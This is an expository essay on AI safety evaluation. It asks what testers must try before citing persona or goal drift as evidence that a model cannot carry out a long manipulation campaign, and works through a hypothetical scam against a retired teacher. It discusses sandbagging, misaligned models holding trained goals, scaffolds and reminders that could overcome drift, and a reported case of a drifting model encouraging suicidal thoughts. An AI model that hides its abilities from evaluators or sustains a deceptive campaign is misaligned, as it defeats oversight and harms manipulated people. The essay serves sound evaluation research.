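# What an evaluator must try before citing persona drift as evidence that an AI model is incapable

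## How persona drift becomes an argument that a model is incapable

Persona drift is a language model's gradual departure, over a long interaction, from the character or manner that its developer trained it or a user told it to keep. Researchers have measured it in settings such as coding assistants and chatbots that play students, and they mostly treat it as a reliability problem. But drift also matters in arguments about safety, because a model that cannot stay in one role for an afternoon seems unlikely to spend several weeks manipulating someone.

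That inference holds only if the drift comes from the model itself and nobody could have prevented it. For example, a fraudster might want a model to befriend a retired teacher online, win her trust over six weeks of separate conversations, and then persuade her to move her savings. If testers try a mock version and the model strays from the plan in the second week, they learn that it failed when they ran it, but the fraudster might still be able to keep it on the plan.

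### Roles, goals and the text a model works from

Developers usually state a model's role, goal and rules in a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) noted that developers who rely on a system prompt assume its instructions will hold throughout the conversation, but they found significant drift within eight rounds. The model bases each reply on its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. The window holds the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents or tool results. As the conversation grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of that text. A six-week campaign may outgrow the window or begin each conversation with a fresh one, and then a person or a program has to decide what to carry over.

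In an invented example, a language school's system prompt casts the model as Marta, a gruff Lisbon baker who makes students order in Portuguese. A student opens with "What's fresh today?" and the model answers, "Rye. Now ask me in Portuguese." Thirty messages later, after describing a miserable week at work, the student asks the same question. The model drops both the persona and the Portuguese lesson, replying, "I'm so sorry it's been a hard week! As an AI I don't sell bread, but here are some ways to unwind."

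Losing the lesson is goal drift, in which a model departs over time from the objective it was given. Either kind of drift can happen alone. The model could turn warm and chatty but still insist on Portuguese, which would be persona drift only, and it would show only goal drift if it stayed a gruff baker but discussed football in English.

Researchers measure persona drift from different starting points. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measures it from a role assigned to the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measures it from the personality the provider specified. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures it from the helpful Assistant character that training produces. In that study, coding and other bounded tasks kept models close to this character, while emotional disclosures and questions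 about the model's own workings pulled them away.

Whether drift supports a safety argument depends heavily on what the model drifts away from. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues studied, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Drift made that model more dangerous. In the fraudster's case, drift would be reassuring only if the model drifted away from the fraudster's script and the campaign suffered as a result.

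Persona drift might not harm a fraud campaign. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines persona drift as a change in a model's observable manner compared with matched reference conversations, and makes no claim about any inner persona. The researchers tested 23 models on the history of a long coding session, and 17 lost at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner. But when models continued the same coding task from such a history, their tool calls became more accurate. The researchers attribute this improvement to the task information in the history, not to the drift. In plain chat without tools, the same histories led models to break formatting rules and write at excessive length. A change of manner is therefore poor evidence of lost ability unless the task depends on that manner, as maintaining a fraudster's false identity does, at least in part.

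Goal drift bears more directly on ability. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as cutting emissions, then sent them news and emails that favoured profit. They scored drift by how the models invested, so output that merely affirmed the goal was not enough to pass.

### What an inability argument has to show

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The others appeal to control measures, the system's own good behaviour, or the judgement of credible AI advisers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) summarises the inability argument as the claim that the system is not capable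 enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. That last condition rules out much of the evidence an evaluator might want to cite, such as a model's refusal to deceive the teacher, which shows a disposition rather than a lack of skill.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, worked out the steps of such an argument with the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the full template, which concerns cyberattacks. The institute's shorter account, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, adds that the approach should work well in other areas.

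An evaluator who follows the template starts with risk models, each of which names a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. For example, a person without technical training might use an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Only the easiest risk models need testing, on the reasoning that an AI system that fails at those will very likely fail at harder ones. The evaluator then turns each risk model into proxy tasks, which are tests whose results should track the real ability. For cyberattacks, these are puzzles in which the solver must break into a computer system to find a hidden string of text. The pass mark corresponds to what a more skilled attacker could do. Finally, the evaluator tests the AI system working alone, with some human oversight, or as an aid to people, and shows that the results stay below the pass mark.

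For the fraudster's campaign, the risk model would involve an ordinary criminal and an isolated target, and the proxy task might be a mock campaign over many conversations. At the last step, the evaluator would cite persona drift to explain a low score.

Besides a low score, the evaluator must show that the testing included enough elicitation. Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, extra computation, further training or a scaffold (software around the model that supplies memory, plans and repeated calls). Goemans and colleagues distinguish two ways a score can understate ability. In "prosaic" under-elicitation, the evaluators did not try hard enough. In sandbagging, the model underperforms for strategic reasons, such as to avoid being shut down. Either would give a capable model the score of an incapable one, so the template requires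 evidence against both. Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical in 2024, but by July 2025 *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) cited documented cases in some leading models.

A test score can fall far short of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in the first published tests. Other researchers then built a new scaffold around the same model, and it exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish the minimum a model can do, never the maximum. Applied strictly, this would rule out every argument that a model is incapable. However, they allow that evaluators who are better than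 any likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities could, in principle, rule out misuse by those attackers.

The Institute becomes less confident in the template as scores approach the level at which a system would count as dangerous. Near that threshold, it is less certain that the tests capture the model's real capability, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model is not sandbagging. For example, if the threshold is 50%, a model that scores 5% would need a tenfold improvement to reach it, while a model that scores 45% might need only a better prompt. Even the wider margin gives no guarantee, because the GPT-4 Turbo result was a fourteenfold improvement.

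### The drift argument in numbered steps

Dassanayake and colleagues come closest to putting the drift argument in print. In their framework for safety cases about manipulation, "failure to maintain strategies over extended interactions" counts as evidence that a model cannot plan strategically. They class this as an indirect inability argument, which tries to show that the model lacks a skill the harm requires. A direct argument would show the model failing at manipulation itself. No published standard appears to deal with drift by name, so the following version is a reconstruction:

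1. The harm requires steady pursuit of one goal over several weeks.
2. In tests, the model drifted from its role or goal much sooner than that.
3. The drift reflects a limit of the model, and not of the way the testers set it up.
4. Nobody who matters could remove the drift.
5. Therefore the model cannot do the harm.

In the phrase "nobody who matters", the people who matter are those who might want to cause the harm and could get access to the model. If the concern is that the model might pursue harm on its own, the model counts too.

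The first premise could be false. Dassanayake and colleagues note that a model that understands other people's beliefs and feelings well but plans poorly might still manipulate someone in a short exchange. The fraudster could keep the six-week plan in a notebook and use the model for one evening's conversation at a time. An evaluator can examine this premise by studying how such frauds work, and can establish the second by careful measurement. The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, and a drift measurement alone supports neither.

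Premise 3 is open to question because a drift test records only what a model did with one prompt, one history and one set of tools. The result could look the same if the model was unable to hold the goal, the prompt was vague, the model was sandbagging, or safety training had pulled the model back towards its polite default. In the last case, the testers have observed a safeguard. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that training usually suppresses manipulative behaviour, so evaluators may need to test a version of the model without that training before they count a failure as inability.

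There is also evidence that a drifting model can retain its instructions. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still gave answers that fitted their persona when asked directly, although their unprompted behaviour had slipped. Whether a model drifts can also depend on what happened earlier in the run. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the stock-trading test with newer models. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal over 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, even though their weights and goal had not changed.

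The best support for premise 3 would be an explanation of why drift happens. Leins and colleagues describe one in which a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each piece of earlier text influences the next word, cannot give the task more weight as competing text accumulates. If they are right, some tendency to drift results from the current architecture. Premise 4 would still be open, because software outside the model can restate the goal to the model.

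Premise 4 is that certain attempts would fail, but an ordinary drift test doesn't include those attempts. Some researchers have made them, with mixed results. Ding and colleagues restored the original assistant manner in nearly all the models they measured by inserting one short exchange, though their control trials suggest that other inserted text might have done much the same. Leins and colleagues tried five prompt-based remedies on simulated students, and all five reduced drift without ending it. Premise 4 could therefore be true of some models and some kinds of drift, but someone has to show that it is.

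Failed attempts to stop the drift support premise 4 better when the evaluator is worried about the fraudster than when the worry is a misaligned model acting alone. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for human misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that people can draw out. A misaligned model acting alone might use abilities that its evaluators never found.

Dassanayake and colleagues say that an indirect argument needs more than a low score. The safety case must also use thresholds conservative enough to allow for later gains from tools, fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights) and scaffolds. They consider indirect arguments generally weaker than direct ones, because the evaluator has to assume that the list of necessary skills covers every route to the harm. They do not apply these requirements to drift specifically, but drift counts as indirect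 evidence in their framework.

### When steadiness is a real bottleneck

A small daily chance of a lapse can make failure likely over a long campaign. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of keeping to the plan each day, independent of other days, and one lapse ruins everything. Its chance of getting through three weeks is 0.95^21, or about 34%. That model is a poor tool for the job, and its drift is relevant evidence. But a remedy only has to raise the daily chance to 99% for the three-week chance to reach about 81%.

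Researchers who study drift take seriously the idea that it limits the harm a model can do. Arike and colleagues write that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues a goal of its own, becomes substantially more dangerous once it can follow a deceptive goal coherently over a long period. Menon and colleagues remark that models' failure to hold goals currently limits the risk of manipulation.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a related argument in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It described Claude Opus 4 as unreliable on tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent action, and treated this as a reason to doubt that the model could carry out many-step plans. Anthropic had much more evidence than a record of failures. The model made errors even in small software projects, where Anthropic had put the most effort into drawing out its abilities.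 Sandbagging seemed unlikely, since Anthropic had trained hard for reliability and the model's lapses limited how widely people used it. Premise 3 needs this kind of support, although the evidence here comes from software work and may not carry over to a confidence trick. On separate tests of sabotage skills, Anthropic acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation and that better prompts might noticeably raise the scores.

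Claims of this kind also go out of date quickly. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited limits on complex long-term plans, and its staff saw gaps in how the model managed week-long tasks. None of the 16 staff surveyed thought that three months of better scaffolding and tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. Yet Anthropic called its case for ruling out that level of autonomy "more tenuous than for any previous model". On one test, a new scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was limited more by its tooling than by anything fundamental. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days.

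## Stating the claim and deciding how much elicitation it requires

The claim that a model "drifts too much to run a long scam" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which model, how long the scam lasts or who is using the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a way to put an upper bound on some measure of risk for particular models in a particular deployment, so an evaluator who uses this definition has to specify those details. The evaluator gets the bound by eliciting the model's best performance on a proxy task and extrapolating from it to the harm.

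For the fraudster and the retired teacher, the natural measure is the share of campaigns that end with her moving her savings. The claim is clearer if it doesn't mention drift, because a model could drift in half its conversations and still get the money.

### What to write down

The claim should specify the model version, the surrounding software and the hosting service that people will actually use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Best Practice* that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. Some providers shorten the context window, and some store the weights at lower numerical precision. Either could make a model lose track of a conversation sooner, so an evaluator who uses a cheap host might mistake the effects of hosting for a limit of the model. The network suggests doing a small trial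 run first to check whether the results roughly match the developer's reported scores.

The claim needs to give duration in messages, amount of text and number of restarts with an empty context window, as well as in weeks. Any of these three might cause drift, but nothing happens to the model between messages, even if the teacher's campaign lasts six weeks. A campaign of 30 conversations with 40 messages each has 1,200 messages and at least 29 restarts. An evaluator who states the claim in these units can run the whole campaign in a few days with a simulated teacher and compare it with published drift experiments, many of which stop after a few dozen exchanges.

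A loosely worded claim does the most damage when it is vague about the success rate. "The model usually fails" is too vague because a fraudster can run many campaigns at once, and a model that completes 1% of them would still complete about three in every 300. The evaluator therefore needs to show that the success rate is very low, which takes a lot of testing. If 20 independent mock campaigns all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1% at the same confidence, the evaluator would need roughly 300 failures in a row.

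Average scores also don't show how a model fails. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton University researchers sent to the US standards agency, draws on a study of 14 leading models and more than 500 benchmark runs. It points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one on the same identifiable tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. Only the first kind of failure allows a targeted fix. If a model always drops the fraudster's plan when the teacher talks about her late husband, the fraudster can take over those conversations himself, but if it drops the plan at random, he has to monitor every conversation.

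The Princeton researchers also found that reliability barely improved between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily. That gives the drift argument some support, since a model could become much cleverer without becoming much steadier. But their benchmarks did not test whether a determined user could have made the models steadier, and the inability argument depends on the answer.

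A testable claim might be: "If one experienced fraudster with ordinary access, no programming skill and $5,000 spends three months trying to keep version X of this model on the plan, the model will complete fewer than 1% of mock campaigns, each consisting of 30 conversations and 1,200 messages. The model will have its full context window and a file for notes." A critic can dispute a specific part of this claim, for example by pointing out that fraud gangs employ programmers.

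### Who might remove the drift

The last part of that claim, about the fraudster and his resources, determines how hard the evaluator has to try. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, although the techniques overlap. "Human-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could get out of a model by prompting it, building software around it or training it further. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in its deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. In both, the evaluator uses a stand-in at least as dangerous as the untrusted person or model it replaces. A team of testers replaces the human attacker, and a deliberately pessimistic version of the model replaces the original.

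For persona drift, it helps to separate human attackers into users with ordinary access and people who hold the weights, and to treat a misaligned model acting for itself as a third case.

An ordinary user who reaches the model through a chat product or a paid API can rewrite the prompt, paste in reminders, start new conversations, keep the plan in a notebook and connect ready-made agent software, but cannot change the weights unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Redwood Research considers the limit on what such users can elicit conceptually simple to estimate, because it requires only comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with the users'. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and is probably more skilled on average.

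The comparison is less reassuring for fraud. Fraudsters are far more numerous than lone-wolf terrorists, and the good ones know things about lonely people that machine-learning engineers don't. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in their technical ability, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the output, and in the computing power they can afford. A testing team could easily have more engineering skill and computing power than a fraudster but less subject knowledge. For the mock campaign, it should probably include someone who has investigated such frauds.

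Someone who holds the weights has either downloaded an openly released model or stolen a closed one. Beyond what the ordinary user can do, this person can fine-tune the model to hold a goal, alter its internal activity as it runs, and remove its safety training, all without a developer watching. The thief may be well funded. The European Union's code of practice for AI defines "non-state external threats" as hostile groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A group that could spend that much to steal a model could presumably afford to fine-tune it.

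When a model's weights are open, the evaluator also has to include in the claim either a forecast of later improvements or an end date. Redwood Research warns that better training and scaffolding methods could make an open model much more dangerous after its release, and doubts that any developer can build a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests either forecasting these improvements or monitoring them by rerunning the tests as methods advance. Monitoring works well for a closed model, because the developer can restrict access if a new memory tool fixes the drift, but the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies already released.

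If its deployment gives it a notes file, a memory that persists between conversations or even an email account, a misaligned model could write down its plan and reread it regularly without human help. An evaluator who tested only reminders written by people would miss this. Redwood Research lists three reasons why such a model might do worse in a test than in deployment. It might be sandbagging, it might have kept an aversion to harmful tasks even after training meant to make it help with anything, or it might be imitating humans where another method would work better for it.

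Imitation is easy to overlook in a drift test. A model that copies how people chat over several weeks may drift off topic because people do. The same model might stay on topic if it reread the plan before every message, which hardly anyone would do. Redwood Research gives a comparable case from a benchmark of AI research tasks, where agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants.

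Redwood Research also describes a difficulty that especially affects long campaigns. Suppose a future model learns by continually updating an internal state. Its ability to learn over a month might grow out of abilities it acquired over days, without anyone having trained it on month-long tasks. Standard training methods work badly over very long sequences, so the developer might be unable to train the model to display the month-long ability, and the model could easily hide it. This scenario is hypothetical and concerns one kind of architecture, but if an evaluator fine-tuned such a model and saw no improvement, that would be weak evidence that the model was incapable of a six-week campaign.

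### Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights

In most drift experiments, researchers give the model its goal in a prompt. Later text can crowd the goal out, and a new conversation may not include it. Leins and colleagues describe an attention-based explanation of drift that concerns goals given in a prompt.

A misaligned model would have acquired its goal in training. That goal would be part of the weights, which shape the thousandth message as much as the first. New text could not displace it, as it can displace instructions in the context window, and nobody would have to restate it. A model that stops following the fraudster's instructions by the second week might therefore still pursue a goal of its own consistently.

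Some drift even suggests the opposite. When a model drops the fraudster's charming widower persona and reverts to being a polite assistant, the disposition it learned in training has outlasted the role it was prompted to play. If training had instilled a deceptive goal, the same process might return the model to deception.

Trained dispositions can drift too, as the Assistant character did in Lu and colleagues' study when users made emotional disclosures. A lonely retired teacher would make many such disclosures, so a trained goal might also weaken over six weeks. But an evaluator would have to show this in a model that has such a goal, and showing drift from a system prompt is not enough. All of this is an inference from how language models process text. Experiments that train a goal into the weights would test it more directly.

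### Which attempts each case requires

The table below lists what an evaluator would need to try before using drift in an inability argument. It is a reconstruction based on what each party could do, because none of the official documents discussed below contains such a list. A "helpful-only" model is a version that its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones.

| Attempt | User with ordinary access | Someone holding the weights | Misaligned model acting for itself |
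|---|---|---|---|
| Better initial prompt | Yes, with advice from someone who knows the fraud | Yes | Yes, to supply a goal that the real model would already have |
| Restating the goal | Yes, by hand and on a schedule | Yes | Yes, with the model writing its own reminders |
| Agent scaffold with notes and a plan | Yes, with ready-made tools and some human help | Yes, including custom software | Yes, with every tool and memory the deployment offers |
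| Helpful-only version | Yes, if users might get past the refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning to hold the goal | Only if the developer sells fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, to imitate a goal acquired in training |
| Steering internal activity | No | Yes | Useful as a check |
| Tests for sandbagging | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the argument depends on them most |
| Repeating the tests | When better prompts or tools appear | Before release, with a forecast of later methods | When the deployment gains new tools or memory |

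Sandbagging appears in every column because a human attacker benefits from whatever the model does in deployment. If a model hid its ability to keep a steady persona during testing but showed it afterwards, the fraudster would benefit from that ability. Redwood Research argues more generally that evaluations often need both kinds of elicitation, first to approximate what users could get from the model and then to account for the possibility that the model may have underperformed in the test.

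The table requires the least elicitation for the ordinary user, and a developer with a closed model might reasonably start there. But the resulting claim covers only that user. If the drift persists after the developer tests prompts and a scaffold, it would be a mistake to cite that result in a safety case about a model that might pursue its own goals.

### What official standards require

The most demanding text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be five to 15 such companies.

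Appendix 3.2 of the chapter commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a developer cannot satisfy the appendix by pointing to what its competitors do. Signatories must use techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing, such as sandbagging. Examples of these techniques include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra test-time compute.

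At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and the context in which they expect people to use it, including similar scaffolds and tools. The appendix does not mention drift, but under this general rule testers would have to restate the goal if a fraudster would think of doing so, and fine-tune the model if someone who stole it could. They would also have to include a persistent memory if the product will have one.

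The Code lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must consider. It defines this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers in high-stakes positions, and singles out "multi-turn interactions" as a concern. A system used by one fraudster against one victim would fall outside this definition, but the same system used on many thousands of teachers at once might fall within it. In that case, its ability to keep a campaign going would clearly be in scope.

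The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" alongside long-horizon planning as a possible source of systemic risk, so it treats unreliable behaviour as something that might cause harm. An evaluator who offers drift as reassurance would need to explain why the model's lapses make the harm being assessed less likely and do not create a different one, as Llama 3.3 70B's drift did.

Under the Code, developers should also give testers suitable access, which may include the model's internal activations and a helpful-only version if one exists. They should provide enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is about four weeks, so a team given the minimum could not finish a six-week campaign in real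 time. It would have to simulate some of the elapsed time, and then argue that a simulated two-week silence affects the model as a real one would.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on 30 January 2026. NIST invited comments until 31 March and described the practices as preliminary and voluntary. It does not appear to have published a final version, and the international network still cited the January draft in July. The draft covers tests that software can run and score automatically, which suits a question-and-answer benchmark better than a test of a six-week friendship. According to the Princeton comment, the draft recognises that high-stakes risk assessments may look at best-case or worst-case behaviour, and it advises evaluators to qualify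 their claims. Both points apply to drift, where the model's best campaign matters more than its average one.

NIST has since turned to uplift, the extra ability that a person gains by using an AI system. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"). An uplift study of the fraud would compare fraudsters who have the model with fraudsters who don't. Such a study could make the drift question less important, because if people with a drifting model still take more money than people without one, the drift doesn't show that the model is incapable.

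The international network's guidance is newer than NIST's AI 800-2 draft and builds on it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it on 23 July as the network's first such document. A drift test falls largely outside the guidance's scope. The network excluded evaluations of agents (including their performance on long tasks), propensity evaluations (which measure how likely a model is to behave in some way), and the interpretation of results. A drift test usually measures a tendency over a long task, and arguing from the result that a model is incapable requires interpretation.

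The network says its practices apply to many evaluations of agents, and it refers readers to other sources, including a protocol from the evaluation group METR, for the additional problems those evaluations raise. Two of its practices are useful here. The first is to distinguish comparing models from finding out what a single model can do. An evaluator comparing models may want to hold the prompt constant, but the network warns that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. If researchers give many models the same persona prompt and rank them by drift, the results are good evidence for the ranking but much weaker evidence that the lowest-ranked model couldn't hold the persona.

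The other practice is to keep the cases used to improve the set-up separate from those used for the final score. The network suggests using a handful of items for exploration, then roughly 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls failure to keep them separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. In the mock campaign, testers would refine their reminders and notes on some simulated victims and report results on others.

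Keeping the final test cases separate from the tuning cases matters less for a claim of inability than for a claim about how well a remedy works. Testers who tune on the final cases will usually make the model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error when claiming that it is incapable. Separating the cases can also leave too little data. With 12 simulated victims, a 25% share leaves three for the final score, far too few to support a claim about a 1% success rate. The network acknowledges that the absolute number of cases matters more than the percentages.

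The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers, and it covers elicitation in more detail than the network's scope allows. Its steps include establishing a baseline, deciding in advance what kind of analysis to do, running a pilot, and reporting failed attempts as well as successful ones. Reporting failed attempts is especially valuable for drift because an inability argument consists largely of them. A reader needs to know what the testers tried and how, including the reminders that made no difference.

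The Institute also cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It admits that elicitation is "part science, part craft", and that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. So an evaluator can't assume that reminders will fail on this model because they failed on another one last year, and has to try them again.

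### What developers report

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight developers' safety reports with Appendix 3.2. Its *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* found no mention of elicitation in five of the reports: those for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max. The comparison covers only what the companies disclosed. A developer may have done careful work without describing it, and one that lists many techniques may have applied them badly. But when a developer claims inability without describing its elicitation, people outside the company learn only how the model scored on the test.

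The other three developers reported a good deal about their elicitation. Anthropic described using extended reasoning, repeated attempts, tools, prompts it revised after studying failures, and helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for some tests. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, and 50 retries in tests for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI said that it had used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting on GPT-5 where relevant, but its report did not specify which techniques it had used on which evaluations.

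Very little of the elicitation in the comparison addresses drift. It concerns cyberattacks, weapons, AI research and alignment, and none of the entries is about manipulation. The longest run with a stated length is two hours, in Google DeepMind's tests of machine-learning research. The closest thing to a remedy for drift is in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where the scaffold used resets and automatic summaries to continue a task once the history had grown too long. Anthropic used this method to find software flaws, but a fraudster could try it on a six-week campaign.

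All three companies have released newer models since then, so the comparison describes practice in 2025. It also does not show how much elicitation would have been enough. Even a developer that reports its methods in detail may be unsure, as Anthropic was about its sabotage tests in 2025.

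## Checking that the drift is real and that it costs performance

Suppose testers run the mock campaign, and in the 25th conversation the model drops its charming widower persona and answers the simulated teacher like a customer-service assistant. Before they try to fix this, they need to find out how much it hurt the model's performance and whether the long history caused it. The model might have handled that conversation just as badly on the first day, or any history of that length might have had the same effect.

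### Three scores to collect first

Testers can separate these explanations by giving the model the same task under three conditions. The drifted score is the model's score late in the real interaction, with the history in its context window. The fresh-context score is its score without that history, and the control score is its score after an unrelated history of equal length.

The task has to be part of the six-week campaign and include the history up to that point, because without it the task wouldn't test whether the model can run a campaign. For example, testers might score whether, in conversation 25, the model gets the teacher to agree to another call without breaking character.

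Testers can get the drifted score without disturbing the run by copying the conversation at that point, setting the task on the copy and then discarding it. Ding and colleagues call this "snapshot-then-probe". Asking the model in the live run whether it was still playing the widower would remind it of the role and might undo the drift testers wanted to measure.

The fresh-context score is fair only if the model still has the facts it needs, such as the teacher's name and what the widower has told her about his daughter. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) gave models a problem piece by piece over several messages, then gave them all the pieces as a list in one prompt. They kept a problem only if models did as well on the list as on the original wording, which suggests that the list lost no information. They cite earlier work in which 15 models scored 39% lower on average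 when the information arrived piecemeal. They call the gap behavioural rather than a limit of capability, because the same model does better when it gets the same information in one prompt.

Deleting the history can also hurt performance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, presumably because the model had needed something in its earlier replies. A low score in a fresh context may therefore mean only that the testers deleted information the model needed.

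Researchers disagree about how much harm length does by itself, which affects the choice of control history. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that adding only blank space lowered some models' scores. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that blank or hidden filler is a misleading control. In one test, a small model had to find a fact in up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Readable but irrelevant text barely lowered its accuracy. When Liu hid the same text from the model's attention but left the gap where it had been, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points. Statements that resembled the fact, some of which contradicted it, cut accuracy to between 11% and 21%.

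Liu tested only small models, mostly on one artificial task, but the recommendation to use visible, neutral text is easy to follow. For the mock campaign, the control could be 24 ordinary conversations about gardening and the news. The same simulated teacher should take part in both histories, because a model's style tends to shift towards its partner's. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, other models shifted towards Claude Haiku's style, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

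If the model scores 0.70 in a fresh context, 0.68 after the control history and 0.20 after the real one, something in the real history is lowering the score. If the control score is also about 0.20, the cause is probably the length of the history, and the evaluator should check the context window and the hosting service. If all three scores are low, the model may be bad at the task or may be refusing, and the evaluator shouldn't blame drift.

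When the conversation history lowers performance, the model's own earlier replies are a likely cause. Li and colleagues replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged", and scores improved. Scores improved just as much when they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, so the gain did not come from shortening the text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model that could see its past mistakes made more of them, and it did better when the software kept only the most recent turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same study found that this effect disappears when models reason in writing before they answer. These tasks were simple and repetitive, but if an early mistake causes later ones in a fraud campaign, the fraudster might only need to delete that mistake from the transcript.

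### How much of the loss a remedy restores

Recovered share is the fraction of the lost performance that a remedy brings back:

recovered share = (score after the attempt − drifted score) ÷ (fresh-context score − drifted score)

Suppose a model scores 0.70 in a fresh context, 0.20 after drifting, and 0.55 once the testers add reminders. It lost 0.50 and regained 0.35, so the recovered share is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70.

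No published standard appears to define such a measure for drift, and the name used here is a proposal. Chen and colleagues use the same formula, which they call "recovery rate", for the share of the gap between piecemeal and single-prompt scores that their training closes. They treat the single-prompt score as a ceiling, which is reasonable because they rule out help from stronger models. An evaluator testing for misuse can't rule out such help, since the fraudster may use any tool he likes. The share can therefore exceed 1, in which case the remedy has done more than reverse the drift.

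The ratio is meaningless when the model's fresh-context score is already very low. If a model scores 0.04 in a fresh context, 0.01 after drifting and 0.03 with reminders, it has recovered two-thirds of the loss and still fails almost every time. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) excluded two kinds of writing task, partly because models often scored near the bottom even when they received everything in a single prompt. A low fresh-context score may also reflect a poor prompt or a refusal, so testers should try to raise it before calculating the ratio.

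Small samples also make the ratio unreliable. With 20 runs per score, the 95% interval around the 0.70 in the example is roughly 0.2 to 1.2. With 200 runs, it narrows to about 0.5 to 0.9.

Even an accurate share doesn't show whether the campaign would work. If all 30 conversations had to succeed, a model with a 55% success rate per conversation would almost never finish a campaign, while one with a 90% rate would finish about 4% of them, which is above the 1% limit in the claim under test. A real victim might forgive a few bad conversations, in which case 55% could be enough. The evaluator should report the raw scores alongside the share and run whole campaigns before drawing a conclusion about the harm.

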